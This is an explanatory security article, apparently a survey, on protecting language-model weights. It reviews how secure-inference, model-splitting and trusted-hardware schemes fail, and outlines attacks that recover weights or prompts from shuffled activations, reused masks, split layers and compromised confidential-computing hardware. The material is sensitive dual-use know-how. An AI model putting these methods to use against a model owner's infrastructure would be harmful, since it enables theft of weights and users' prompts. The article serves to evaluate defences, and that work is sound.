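The provider has shuffled the lists differently, but it is easy to see which numbers belong together. For longer lists, the attacker uses a standard algorithm to find the pairing with the smallest total squared difference. This puts every run in the same order as the first, so the attacker can solve for the weights as in the small example.

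The attacker never learns the original order, so the recovered weights have their rows and columns rearranged, but the stolen model works just as well. Suppose the model applies a function f to each output of the layer in the example, and the next layer computes 5f(y₁) + 4f(y₂). If the attacker swaps y₁ and y₂ but also swaps the 5 and the 4, the result is the same. The attacker only has to use the same order for the outputs of one layer and the inputs of the next.

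The attack depends on the truncation error. Without it, every repetition would give the same equation, and one equation can't determine thousands of weights. An attacker can't get slightly different equations by changing the input slightly, because a prompt consists of whole tokens. But the error is so small that the equations are nearly identical, and solving nearly identical equations magnifies any inaccuracy. Li and colleagues therefore used about 16 times as many queries as the theory requires. In some cases they got more accurate weights with 14 fractional bits than with 18. The larger errors at 14 bits made matching slightly harder but made the equations more varied.

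### What the stolen models could do

Li and colleagues tested the attack on Pythia-70m and GPT-2. In the layers they examined, they matched more than 97% of the activations correctly at every precision, and nearly all at 18 bits. The recovered weights typically differed from the originals by 0.0001 to 0.01. To see how well the copies worked, the researchers measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text.

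| | Pythia-70m | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 70 million | 124 million |
| Queries | About 33,000 | About 49,000 |
| Perplexity of the original | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| Perplexity of the stolen copy | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| Perplexity after at most six minutes of fine-tuning | 32.43 | 21.15 |

The raw copies were clearly damaged, but a few minutes of further training repaired nearly all of the damage. Part of the improvement may come from the fine-tuning text rather than the stolen weights, since Li and colleagues don't report how the original models scored after the same training. But nobody could train GPT-2 from scratch in six minutes on ordinary equipment, so the stolen weights must have contained most of what the model had learned.

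They estimate that each attack costs under one dollar, assuming ordinary commercial prices and very short answers, such as "yes" or "no". A service running under linear-only encryption would probably charge more, and it would be slower. At the 3 seconds per token that *PermLLM* reports, 49,000 queries would take about 41 hours.

### Would it work on a larger model?

Li and colleagues say that the recovered weights become less accurate as models grow. In their results, the stolen copy's perplexity was 40% above the original's for Pythia-70m and more than twice the original's for the larger GPT-2. Both models are tiny by current standards.

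The number of queries grows only in proportion to the width of the widest layer. In a model with 4,096 activations per token, the feed-forward step typically widens to 16,384. With the same margin of 16, the attack would take about 262,000 queries, or nine days at 3 seconds each. An attacker could shorten this by querying from several accounts at once. It is unclear whether the equations would still be accurate enough to solve. There seems to be no published test on a larger model, nor any reply from the designers of the attacked systems.

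The attack also recovers less from some systems, such as PermLLM, where the user sees the attention scores but not the queries and keys that produce them. Li and colleagues can then solve only for products of weight matrices. They recovered the combined value and output matrices, with differences below 0.004 for Pythia-70m and 0.14 for GPT-2. They haven't recovered the combined query and key matrices, because the number of unknowns for each attention head is the square of the model's width, or about 590,000 for GPT-2. The query and key matrices make up about a sixth of the weights in a GPT-2 layer. The stolen copies in the table must therefore come from the easier setting, in which the user sees more.

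Li and colleagues suggest two fixes. The provider could add noise to the activations, but enough noise to stop the attack might also make the model's answers worse, so they expect this to help only partly. Alternatively, the parties could compute normalisation under full MPC and reveal only the activations for softmax and GELU. An attacker would then never see both the input and the output of the same matrix multiplication. Normalisation needs only one difficult operation per token, so this would slow the system only slightly. Li and colleagues say this second fix would make recovering the weights impossible, but they don't test it or prove that no other attack would work.

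Exact truncation, as in Sigma, might also help, because repeating a prompt would no longer produce slightly different activations. An attacker would then need another source of near-identical activations, perhaps long prompts that differ in a single early token. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### When the shuffled weights are themselves a working model

Some systems shuffle the weights as well as the activations. The Secure Transformer Inference Protocol (STIP) has three parties: a developer who owns the model, a server that runs it and a user. The developer rearranges the rows and columns of every weight matrix and sends the result to the server. The user gets the secret order for the inputs and outputs, and shuffles each prompt's embeddings before sending them. Dria's *Towards Feasible, Private, Distributed LLM Inference* explains that each rearrangement cancels the one before it, so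 the server can run the model at almost normal speed. Dria lists recovery of the original weights among the attacks STIP prevents.

Centaur, a system built by Luo and colleagues, also gives a cloud server the rearranged weights, but the developer and the server process the user's data as shares. For nonlinear layers, the developer sends its shares to the server, which then sees the shuffled activations. Luo and colleagues report that Centaur was 5 to 30 times as fast as earlier MPC systems on two models, with no loss of accuracy. They calculate that the server has a 1 in d! chance of working out most of the original matrices, where d is the number of activations per token.

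That calculation doesn't matter to a thief, who has no need to restore the original order. The attack by Li and colleagues shows that a model with consistently rearranged weights gives the same answers as the original. In Centaur, the cloud server also holds the rearranged embedding table, which lets it turn any text into correctly rearranged inputs. Anyone who copies the server's disk can probably run the model elsewhere.

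STIP withholds the embedding table from the server and disguises which output stands for which token. But every user receives the embedding table and the secret orderings, so an intruder on the server needs only an ordinary user account to assemble a complete model. Luo and colleagues assume that the cloud server and the user don't collude, which is very unreliable if anyone can sign up. Dria recommends changing the secret ordering regularly, which makes it harder for a former user to read other people's prompts. This doesn't protect the weights from theft, because each reordered version is another working copy.

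Schemes for running a model on a customer's own device deal with this problem by using rearrangements that don't all cancel. In TransLinkGuard, a trusted execution environment (TEE) must reorder the activations in every layer, so the file on the device is useless without the TEE. The TEE hides the new order by adding a random mask. Computing the effect of a fresh mask takes a long time, so a fast implementation combines a few masks prepared in advance.

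Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) broke a simulated system of this kind in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*. With ten prepared masks, every mask the TEE produces is a mixture of the same ten lists. An attacker who controls the device first submits a few all-zero inputs, so that only masks come back, and uses these to work out how to filter out any mixture of those lists. The attacker then submits inputs with a single 1, placed in each position in turn, and sees where the 1 ends up.

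The attack took about 6 minutes for one layer of LLaMA-3 8B, so all 32 layers would take about three hours. Saini and colleagues report that it also works at the scale of a model with 405 billion weights. Fresh masks would prevent the attack, but they would increase the wait for the first token from 3.61 seconds to 187 seconds.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) also found a weakness common to existing lightweight schemes for disguising weights, which they describe in *Game of Arrows*. In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues conclude that the fast schemes are insecure, and that the secure ones are slow because they have to call the trusted execution environment (TEE) so often.

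### Attacks that recover prompts instead

Several well-known attacks on shuffling threaten the user rather than the model's owner. *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) shows how to recover prompts from shuffled activations. The attacker runs the model on every possible first token, checks which one produces activations that match the shuffled ones, then repeats this for each later token. Shuffling the numbers within a list of activations doesn't prevent this, because the attacker sorts both lists before comparing them.

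The attacker first tries the tokens that the same model predicts are most likely, which cuts the search to about 100 tokens per step on average. Recovering a 50-token prompt took around two minutes. In tests on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 with 1,000 prompts per setting, Thomas and colleagues recovered at least 97.6% of the prompts perfectly, even when both the tokens and the numbers within each token's list were shuffled.

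STIP and Centaur both rely on a theorem that seemed to rule out recovering a prompt from shuffled activations. Under the theorem, a shuffled list of activations reveals no more on average about the original list, as measured by distance correlation, than a single number computed from the original would. The designers assumed that nobody could recover a prompt from a single number. But an attacker who can list the candidate tokens only needs different tokens to give different numbers, which Thomas and colleagues show is very likely.

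The attacker must be able to run the model, and *Hidden No More* (2025), the conference version of the paper, describes the attack as one on models with public weights. The servers in STIP and Centaur can use their rearranged weights instead of public ones, which is further evidence that the rearranged weights work. Thomas and colleagues count PermLLM among the systems they broke, but in PermLLM the user sees the shuffled activations and already knows the prompt, so the danger is to the weights.

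Some newer systems protect only prompts, so their results don't show whether the model is safe from theft. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a 671-billion-weight DeepSeek model at about normal speed and lost at most 3.5% accuracy. The model is far larger than any with published times under standard MPC. But the user's machine disguises the model before sending it to the server, so the user must already have the readable weights. In GELO, Belikov and Fedotov treat the weights as public. They use a fresh random mixture for each batch of activations, partly because anyone who knows the original weights can easily undo a fixed rearrangement like STIP's.

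### Checking what each party sees

An owner reading such a paper should list everything each party sees in readable form over many queries, not just one, and then check which items the security proof covers. Luo and colleagues' simulation proof for Centaur, for instance, covers only the values that remain as shares. They argue that the shuffled activations are protected based on distance correlation, and that the weights are protected by the number of possible orderings.

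Another gap in PermLLM is that its masks don't fully hide the weights. The provider sends the user's machine a masked copy of the weights, which standard secret sharing would hide perfectly. To run faster on graphics processors, PermLLM uses ordinary decimal numbers and masks that are typically 100 times as large as the weights, so the copy reveals a little about each weight. PermLLM acknowledges the loss of perfect secrecy and notes that the system could use whole numbers instead.

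| System | Who sees activations, and in what form | Where the weights are | What is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| PermLLM | The user, shuffled | Readable at the provider, masked at the user | Weights: Li and colleagues broke the same defence on small models |
| STIP | The server, shuffled | Rearranged on the server | Prompts, and weights if the intruder is also a user |
| Centaur | The cloud server, shuffled | Readable at the developer, rearranged on the cloud server | Prompts, and weights if someone copies the server's disk |
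| TransLinkGuard with prepared masks | The device's owner, partly masked and reordered | Rearranged on the device, with the key in a TEE | Weights: Saini and colleagues recovered them in simulation |
| Lin and colleagues' system | The server, disguised | Readable at the user | Prompts only, since the user already has the weights |
| GELO | An untrusted accelerator, freshly mixed | Public | Prompts only |

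## Is it enough to give each party different parameters?

Model splitting gives each party some of the model's parameters in readable form, usually a run of consecutive layers. Each party runs its own layers and passes the activations to the next. No party holds the whole model, and the overhead is small because the machines do ordinary arithmetic on readable numbers. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, mention Petals, a system that splits models among volunteers' machines and generates up to 6 tokens per second from a model with 70 billion parameters. Going by Ma and colleagues' measurements, full MPC takes several seconds per token for a model a tenth of that size.

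A single share of a secret-shared model contains no information about the weights. If three parties each hold a third of the model's layers instead, a thief who steals one party's portion gets the actual weights of those layers. The thief then only has to replace the remaining layers, so the protection depends on how hard that is.

### What it costs to replace a missing layer

In *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) tried to measure whether this is enough. They wanted to give each party a veto over a model's training and use, but considered MPC and homomorphic encryption too slow for training large networks. In their example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the others. During training, Bob sends Alice the gradients, the numbers used to update her weights.

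They call the thief's task "model completion". The thief has all the training data and every parameter except the missing ones, and has to get back to the original performance. Its hardness is

(training steps to complete the model) ÷ (training steps to create it)

using the fastest retraining method available. A hardness of 0 means that the missing part costs nothing to replace, and 1 means that the thief might as well start from scratch. Martic and colleagues also measured partial recovery. The 80% level, for instance, is 80% of the way from an untrained model's performance to the best the original achieved, and both step counts then stop at that level.

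In each experiment they trained a network, then reset one part of it (usually a single layer) to random values. They tried retraining the whole network and retraining only the reset part. On one network they also tried larger replacement layers and other ways of drawing the random values, but neither helped. The table gives results for the better of the two retraining methods, and the ranges show how the amount of retraining needed varied with the part they reset.

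| Network | Task | Cost of full recovery | Cost of reaching the 80% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Recognising images | 39–44% | 8–22% |
| ResNet50 | Recognising images | 34–36% | 1–8% |
| A3C | Playing Atari games | 11–66% | 5–57% |
| Rainbow | Playing Atari games | 70–71% | 59–66% |
| IMPALA | Acting in 3D environments | 39–51% | 33–55% (for the 90% level) |

Full recovery took about 40% of the original training in many settings, but a thief could often get a slightly worse copy with much less. ResNet50 was especially easy to repair to the 80% level. Like language models, it is a residual network, in which each block adds to its input instead of replacing it, so losing one block leaves much of the information intact.

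The number of missing weights made little difference. AlexNet's first layer has about 35,000 weights and one of its later layers has 16.8 million, yet replacing either took about 40% of the original training. An owner therefore can't judge a split's safety by the percentage of weights each party holds. Position mattered more in A3C, where replacing the first layer took 66% of the original training and replacing the final part that estimates future rewards took 11%.

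The last three networks in the table learned from the results of their own actions (reinforcement learning). They were mostly harder to complete, because a damaged agent plays badly and has to gather useful experience again. When the attacker also had Rainbow's stored experience, the training needed to replace its second layer fell from 70% to 39%.

### How far to trust the 40%

Martic and colleagues call their results upper bounds and think much faster retraining methods probably exist. Some of the AlexNet figures seem to reflect the training schedule more than the missing layer. They first cut the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, after 60,000 steps in the original training and after 30,000 in retraining. At the 90% level, the hardness was exactly 0.5 for every layer they reset, which is the ratio of 30,000 to 60,000. An attacker might have finished faster by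 cutting the learning rate earlier.

A party to a split model also has information that the thief in these experiments lacked. If Bob holds the layers on both sides of Alice's layer, he sees all its inputs and outputs. He can train a replacement to reproduce those outputs directly, without retraining the whole network, and if her part is a single matrix, he can solve for it with linear equations. Martic and colleagues mention that an attacker might have past activations but didn't test that case.

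On the other hand, their thief had the complete training data, which someone who steals part of a frontier model may not have.

For GPT-4, even 40% would be about $31 million by RAND's figure, which would deter most criminals but not a state. The veto that splitting gives each party is also limited, because the others can replace a partner who objects by paying to train a substitute for that partner's layers.

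Nobody seems to have published the same reset experiment on a language model. The closest test is in *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024), which skipped up to seven consecutive blocks in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2-7B without retraining. Skipping early blocks severely damaged the models' predictions, and skipping the last ones did less harm. *SLIP* recommends protecting blocks near the beginning and end because losing those does the most harm. If a party holds only middle layers, a thief may therefore almost be able to do without them.

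Splitting is probably weakest when the owner has fine-tuned a public model, because the thief can replace the missing layers with their public versions. Attacks on models that run on customers' devices already use the similarity between private and public models. *MirageNet* (2026) describes an attacker who compares private weights with public ones to find and recover the disguised weights. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026), the attacker combines the public model, at most 1% of the task data, and several disguised versions of the private model recorded as the keys change.

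### Does one honest server suffice?

*Secure Multiparty Generative AI* (Shrestha, Ravichandran and Kim, 2024) claims that a split model is secure as long as one server is honest. The paper calls its method secure multi-party computation, but the servers hold ordinary layers rather than secret shares.

In this design, a client machine under the owner's control keeps the embedding table, the first and last layers, and the output head. It sends activations to one server at a time without revealing which layers that server holds. With Llama 3.1 8B, the client keeps about 1.5 billion weights. The other 6.5 billion go to one server, or to two servers with 3.3 billion each. Three machines hold identical copies of each piece so that the client can compare their outputs.

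The claim fails in the two-piece version because of those copies. Suppose five of the six servers are compromised. The honest server's layers are also on two of the compromised ones, so the attacker has both pieces, which make up 81% of the weights. Compromising one server from each group would have been enough. Hiding the order of the layers doesn't help much either, since two pieces can be ordered in only two ways and the attacker can try both.

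Without the copies, an honest server would keep its own 3.3 billion weights secret, but the attacker would still have the other server's 3.3 billion in readable form. Shrestha and colleagues are right that the servers alone can't assemble the entire model, because the client always keeps part of it. An attacker with only the servers' weights would still have to reconstruct two of the 32 layers and the embedding and output tables. Shrestha and colleagues did not test how hard that is.

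The copies are there to catch tampering. The client reduces each server's answer to a short fingerprint and accepts an answer if most of the three fingerprints are similar. The comparison has to allow for small differences, because honest servers with different graphics processors don't always get identical results (in text generation, their fingerprints matched 98.9% of the time). A dishonest server might therefore make small changes without being detected, and two dishonest servers with the same piece could outvote the honest one.

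Extra copies of each piece help expose tampering, but they also give an attacker more copies to steal. If each server independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, an attacker has a 0.25% chance of getting both pieces when there is one copy of each, and a 2% chance when there are three. Authentication codes on secret shares avoid this problem because they detect tampering without duplicating anything readable.

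The design is also slower than a single machine, which generated about 40 tokens per second. Putting the layers on outside servers in one piece reduced the rate to between 2.7 and 4.3 tokens per second, and splitting them into two pieces reduced it to about one. Most of the delay came from sending data over the internet, including stored results for earlier tokens, which Shrestha and colleagues were working to reduce.

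### Pieces that stop fitting together

When many volunteers run a split model, an attacker can join, copy a few layers, leave, and rejoin under another name until they have every layer. Long and colleagues at Pluralis Research try to prevent this by making layers copied at different times incompatible.

One method divides the model into stages, each a group of consecutive layers run by a different machine. Every so often, one machine draws a random invertible matrix and multiplies the weights at the end of its stage by it. The next machine multiplies the weights at the start of its own stage by the inverse. The two changes cancel, so the model's answers stay the same. Both machines then delete the matrix.

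For example, suppose the first stage produces the numbers 3 and 1, and the second begins by computing

2 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 11

The random change turns every pair (x, y) into (−y, x). The first stage now produces −1 and 3, and the second stage's weights become −5 and 2:

(−5) × (−1) + 2 × 3 = 11

A thief who copied the first stage before the change and the second stage after it would get (−5) × 3 + 2 × 1 = −13.

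This protects readable layers in roughly the way that refreshing protects shares. Adding each layer's input to its output links the changes at the start and end of a stage, so a thief needs copies of every stage taken at nearly the same time. A machine holds the latest random matrix before deleting it, and a thief can use that matrix to convert a stage by one step. All the copies must therefore come from within three consecutive steps.

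Long and colleagues tested this on Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. After 10,000 changes, the models predicted text as well as before, as long as each machine kept a high-precision copy of its weights to stop rounding errors from building up. They estimate that with a change every 30 seconds, the Llama model takes 3% longer to run and uses 10% more graphics memory.

The method also works during training, which MPC can't yet do for large language models. GPT-2 models trained this way were almost identical to ordinary ones, and training took 1.6% longer. But the method doesn't work with the Adam optimizer, whose stored squares of past gradients can't be converted to match the random changes, so Long and colleagues used Muon instead. They ran everything on single machines, so the overhead on a real network of volunteers is unknown.

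None of this protects against attackers who hold every stage at the same time. Their pieces fit together, and they have the whole model. Long and colleagues give a formula for the chance of this within any three steps:

(1 − (1 − p)³ᴿ)ˢ

Here p is the fraction of machines that the attacker controls, R is the number of copies of each stage and S is the number of stages. With ten stages, five copies of each and an attacker who controls 1% of the machines, the attacker's chance of success in any three steps is about three in a billion. Over a million steps, which take almost a year at 30 seconds each, the chance rises to about 0.3%. An attacker with 5% of the machines has a 0.2% chance in any three steps and would almost certainly succeed within a day. The formula assumes that machines move to random stages at every step. Long and colleagues recommend leaving machines where they are and making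 newcomers wait, which would lower the attacker's chance.

Long and colleagues also considered two ways an attacker could make old and new pieces fit together. The first uses activations. If the same input passes through the model before and after the random changes, the attacker sees the same activations in two forms and can solve for the matrix that converts one into the other. They consider this impractical because the same data is very unlikely to reach the attacker's machines twice. That is reasonable for training, but an attacker who is also a customer could send the same prompt again. Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 activations per token, so a prompt of a few thousand tokens might provide enough equations to find the matrix. Checks for fake activations wouldn't help, since these would be real. There seems to be no published test of this attack.

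The second way is to retrain. Long and colleagues combined mismatched layers of Llama 3.2 1B into a model that at first predicted text about as badly as a random one. Training this model to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the compute needed to train a new model to the same perplexity. Reaching a perplexity of 17 took about 80%.

These percentages may not apply to a real theft. The experiment scored models on text that tests only a narrow part of what a model can do. Meta's released version scores roughly 19 on it, but a new model of the same size reached 17 after training on 20 billion tokens, far fewer than Meta used. The experiment also mismatched the boundary between every pair of adjacent layers. If three companies each held a third of the model, only two boundaries would be mismatched. A thief could freeze the stolen layers and train one conversion matrix for each boundary, each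 with about 4 million numbers, which might take much less computing.

Long and colleagues acknowledge that if no one can assemble the weights, no one can inspect or easily disable them, which could help people run a harmful model without fear of a takedown.

### Keeping the most valuable part at home

SLIP, which Refael and colleagues developed mainly at Microsoft, splits individual weight matrices instead of assigning whole layers to different machines. A trusted machine keeps a small but important part of certain matrices. An untrusted machine, such as a customer's laptop, holds the rest and does most of the computation.

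To decide what to keep, they use singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple components. Each component has a size, called its singular value. Take a layer with two inputs, a and b:

| | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer | 6a + 4b | 4a + 6b |
| Component with singular value 10 | 5a + 5b | 5a + 5b |
| Component with singular value 2 | a − b | −a + b |

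The trusted machine keeps the large component, and the untrusted machine gets the small component. If a = 3 and b = 1, the trusted machine computes 20 and 20, the untrusted machine computes 2 and −2, and the sums are the correct outputs, 22 and 18. The trusted machine does little arithmetic because it can add a and b once and multiply the result by 5.

In the language models that Refael and colleagues tested, the singular values fell off quickly, so the models depended heavily on a few components. Removing fewer than ten components from one type of matrix in a single block could raise a model's perplexity from about 10 to several thousand.

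The trusted machine also has to mask the activations, or the untrusted one could solve for the missing component. It adds random masks of 40 and 70 to the activations 3 and 1, and sends 43 and 71. The untrusted machine returns −28 and 28. The trusted machine has already computed that the masks contribute −30 and 30, and subtracts these to get 2 and −2. In a real system the numbers wrap around, as in secret sharing.

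Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025), in *SLIP-SEC*, add a check for tampering. The trusted machine draws two secret multipliers in advance, such as 2 and 5, and applies them to the exposed component:

2(a − b) + 5(−a + b) = −3a + 3b

For the masked inputs this gives −3 × 43 + 3 × 71 = 84. The untrusted machine's answers should give the same total, and 2 × (−28) + 5 × 28 is also 84. If it returned −27 instead of −28, the total would be 86 and the trusted machine would stop. When the arithmetic wraps around at a prime p, a false answer has a 1 in p chance of passing a check. Over L layers with k checks each, the chance of accepting a wrong result is at most L/pᵏ.

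Jain and colleagues prove that an untrusted machine that follows the protocol learns nothing from the masked messages, however much computing power it has. They prove this for simple networks without attention, but expect the method to work for other layers. The larger gap is that they assume, rather than prove, that the decomposition is "safe", meaning that the exposed part is no more useful to a thief than querying the model. Refael and colleagues hypothesize that every large language model has a safe decomposition, and support this with experiments.

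In their main experiment, an attacker took the exposed part of Phi-2 and fine-tuned it for ten passes through Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. When 92% to 97.5% of the parameters were exposed, the attacker couldn't restore the model's performance. But the attacker used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights. This is a much weaker attack than the full retraining on the original data that Martic and colleagues tried.

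The exposed part can also reveal a lot about the hidden one, because the components of a matrix are always at right angles to each other. In the example, a thief who sees a − b can tell that the hidden component must use a + b, and lacks only its size. Refael and colleagues prove that hiding one component is therefore not enough, and they typically hide 50. But even then, in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the exposed part would reduce the unknowns to a 50 × 50 grid, or 2,500 numbers, unless rounding made it too imprecise. A thief might find these numbers by training only them, though no published attack seems to have used this method. The owner could avoid the problem by dividing the matrix differently, since the proofs about masked messages work for any two parts that add up to the original.

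Another weakness is that the untrusted machine runs the undivided layers by itself and can read their activations. If the protected blocks are at the beginning and end of the model, the machine receives every output of the early ones. Its operator could train replacements for those blocks to match the outputs, an attack that the test on Phi-2 didn't include.

SLIP's speed is uncertain too. Refael and colleagues calculated that a simplified version of Llama 2 would take 0.22 seconds, with the trusted machine doing about 1.5% of the arithmetic. Their formula counts the network's 35-millisecond delay only once, but the machines have to exchange messages for each of 70 divided matrices, which would take about 2.5 seconds. The sizes they list also imply 74 megabytes of traffic for 32 tokens, which would take another 3 seconds on their assumed connection.

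The 1.5% also excludes preparing a fresh mask for every activation, which takes the trusted machine about as much arithmetic as the untrusted machine does on the divided matrices. To save work, the calculation mixes 50 prepared masks instead. Saini and colleagues broke a simulated system that reused masks in this way, and the proofs of secrecy don't cover this reuse.

### What one or two break-ins yield

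In the table, a "piece" is a run of layers. The first row shows full secret sharing for comparison.

| Scheme | What one compromised party gives the attacker | What two give | Does anyone detect tampering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-server secret sharing with authentication codes | Random-looking numbers | The whole model | Yes |
| Plain splitting into two pieces | Half the layers, readable | The whole model | No |
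| Shrestha and colleagues' two-piece design | 41% of the weights, readable | 81%, if the servers hold different pieces | Yes, if most copies of each piece are honest |
| Unextractable Protocol Models | One readable stage | Two stages, which fit together if copied at nearly the same time | Only with a separate check, which the design assumes |
| SLIP and SLIP-SEC | From the untrusted machine, 92–97.5% of the parameters in the successful Phi-2 tests; from the trusted one, the divided matrices in full | The whole model | SLIP-SEC detects it on the untrusted machine |

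With every scheme here except secret sharing, one break-in gives a thief part of the model, and the thief can then start working on the rest in private. The owner can't take the stolen part back, and refreshing or replacing the other parts won't stop the thief from training substitutes for them.

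## How does it compare with secure hardware, encryption and tighter access controls?

For a frontier model, the main practical alternative to MPC is secure hardware. A trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a chip, can run a whole model at close to normal speed while hiding its weights from the machine's operator. But the weights are complete and readable inside the chip, so one break-in can expose the entire model. Homomorphic encryption avoids that weakness but is even slower than MPC. Encrypted storage and access controls require little computation, but the weights are still readable while the model runs.

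### How a trusted execution environment works

A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines, managed by software called a hypervisor that can normally read all their memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP create confidential virtual machines, whose memory the hypervisor cannot read. The processor encrypts each machine's memory with a separate key that never leaves the chip.

Before sending any weights, the owner has to check that the machine is genuine, through a procedure called remote attestation. When a confidential virtual machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint, called a measurement, of the virtual machine's software. It signs a report containing the measurement with a key that traces back to the chip's maker. The owner checks the signature, compares the measurement with the expected one, and only then releases the key that decrypts the weight file.

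Language models also need a GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examines how NVIDIA's H100 extends the protected area to include one. The GPU relies on a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. The two establish session keys and encrypt the weights as they travel between the chips. The GPU then decrypts the weights and keeps them unencrypted in its memory, behind internal firewalls.

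*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the weights as encrypted even in GPU memory on the newer Blackwell chips, but does not test this protection. The encryption matters mainly against an attacker who can open the chip package and probe the memory inside. NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks, which are difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

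*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that a TEE separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it. The owner of the weights no longer has to trust the cloud operator, but does have to trust both the processor's maker and NVIDIA, as well as all the software inside the virtual machine. A bug in the serving program can expose the weights just as it would on an ordinary server. Outsiders also cannot easily check NVIDIA's part, because much of the firmware is secret. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reports that the H100 encrypts the contents of its command messages but not all of the data that organises the message queue.

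TEEs don't protect availability. Whoever controls the host can switch it off.

### What secure hardware costs

Asad and Grunseid ran models on Blackwell GPUs with and without protection on the same server. A model with 229 billion weights ran about 1.5% slower with protection on four GPUs and about 3% slower on eight. The server's eight GPUs have nearly 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total, enough for a trillion weights at 8 bits each. Asad and Grunseid did not measure models spread over several servers.

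These figures depend on careful configuration. In confidential mode, each command that the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because it travels over an encrypted channel. One simulated step of text generation needed 181 commands and took 2.41 times as long as normal. When Asad and Grunseid combined the commands into one reusable batch, the step took 1.04 times as long as normal. Standard serving software that doesn't do this ran 30% to 40% slower.

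The measured slowdown from confidential computing varies on older chips. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured losses of 4% to 8% on the H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found that total output fell by 15% for a model with 7 billion weights and 17.5% for one with 30 billion, while users waited 22% and 28% longer, respectively, for the first token. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the overhead on an H200 was high for short inputs and small batches, but shrank as they grew.

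Even the worst of these figures is far smaller than the 73-fold slowdown that Gupta and colleagues measured for MPC. TEEs can also protect training, which MPC can't yet do for large models. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 10% to 13% when training models with about 40 billion weights on eight GPUs.

### Attacks through the host's software

Two attacks published in November 2026 let a malicious host read confidential virtual machines on AMD processors. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes both.

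Mior interferes with the processor as it starts up, when a security processor on the chip fills in a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. Researchers at ETH Zurich redirected the security processor's writes to a graphics card they controlled. They believe the security processor reads the values back to check them, which the card allowed. Start-up finished without an error, but part of the real table was never filled in. The hypervisor could then change the table's protections, switch a virtual machine into debug mode and read or alter its memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts.

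*Mior* (2026) calls this a software-only attack. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor, the server's start-up firmware and a device such as a graphics card. A cloud operator controls all three on a server that runs language models.

The researchers also copied a harmless program's measurement into a malicious virtual machine, which then passed attestation as the harmless program. An attacker could use this to steal weights without breaking into the machine that serves them. If the owner releases the decryption key to any machine with the right measurement, the attacker can start a malicious virtual machine with a copied measurement and request the key.

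The Skyfall attack reads data that a virtual machine leaves in the processor's cache when the hypervisor deliberately makes the machine fail to start. *SKYFALL* explains that the processor uses short hashes of memory addresses to guess where data is in the cache, and that an attacker can choose an address with a matching hash. In a test, the researchers recovered a disk-encryption key, which would be enough to decrypt any weights stored on that disk.

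AMD's fixes for both attacks are dated August 12. According to The Hacker News, AMD planned to give server makers the firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. Customers then have to install an update from the server maker, so many machines are probably still vulnerable.

An attacker may also be able to divert the connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to an encrypted connection. None stopped an attacker from showing the client a genuine server's report while sending the client's data to a compromised machine. An owner who sends a decryption key over such a connection could lose it this way.

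Other attacks target the weights more directly. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by watching patterns in encrypted memory. In *GPUBreach* (2026), an attacker who shared a GPU with a language model gained access to its weights using Rowhammer, which flips bits by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. The researchers used the weights to identify the model's family.

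### Attacks with brief physical access

In October 2025, researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that uses a small device costing less than $1,000, placed between a memory module and its slot, to observe the encrypted traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it extracted keys from Intel and AMD systems, including attestation keys from fully updated machines. With those keys, an attacker can make an unprotected machine pass NVIDIA's attestation.

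AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans to fix this, because SEV-SNP isn't meant to stop physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats these attacks as out of scope.

De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built a newer device that discards data instead of watching it. Its parts cost $159. The attack works because these processors can decrypt old data from memory without detecting that it is out of date. When the processor writes a new value, the device causes an error that makes the memory module drop the write, and blocks the warning, so the old value stays in place.

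De Meulemeester and colleagues attacked Intel TDX by dropping the writes that should have cleared a new page table, which tells the processor where a virtual machine's memory is. The attacker's old data stayed in the table and allowed access to any address. Each attempt then had a 50% chance of switching a victim virtual machine into debug mode, after which the host could copy its memory in readable form. Intel's stronger memory-integrity setting blocks this, but attackers can still forge their own virtual machine's measurement.

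The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the attacker must also control the server's software. That rules out most criminals. But De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that data-centre staff, someone in the supply chain or a government with legal powers could install the device the attack needs, and these are some of the attackers a frontier lab worries about most.

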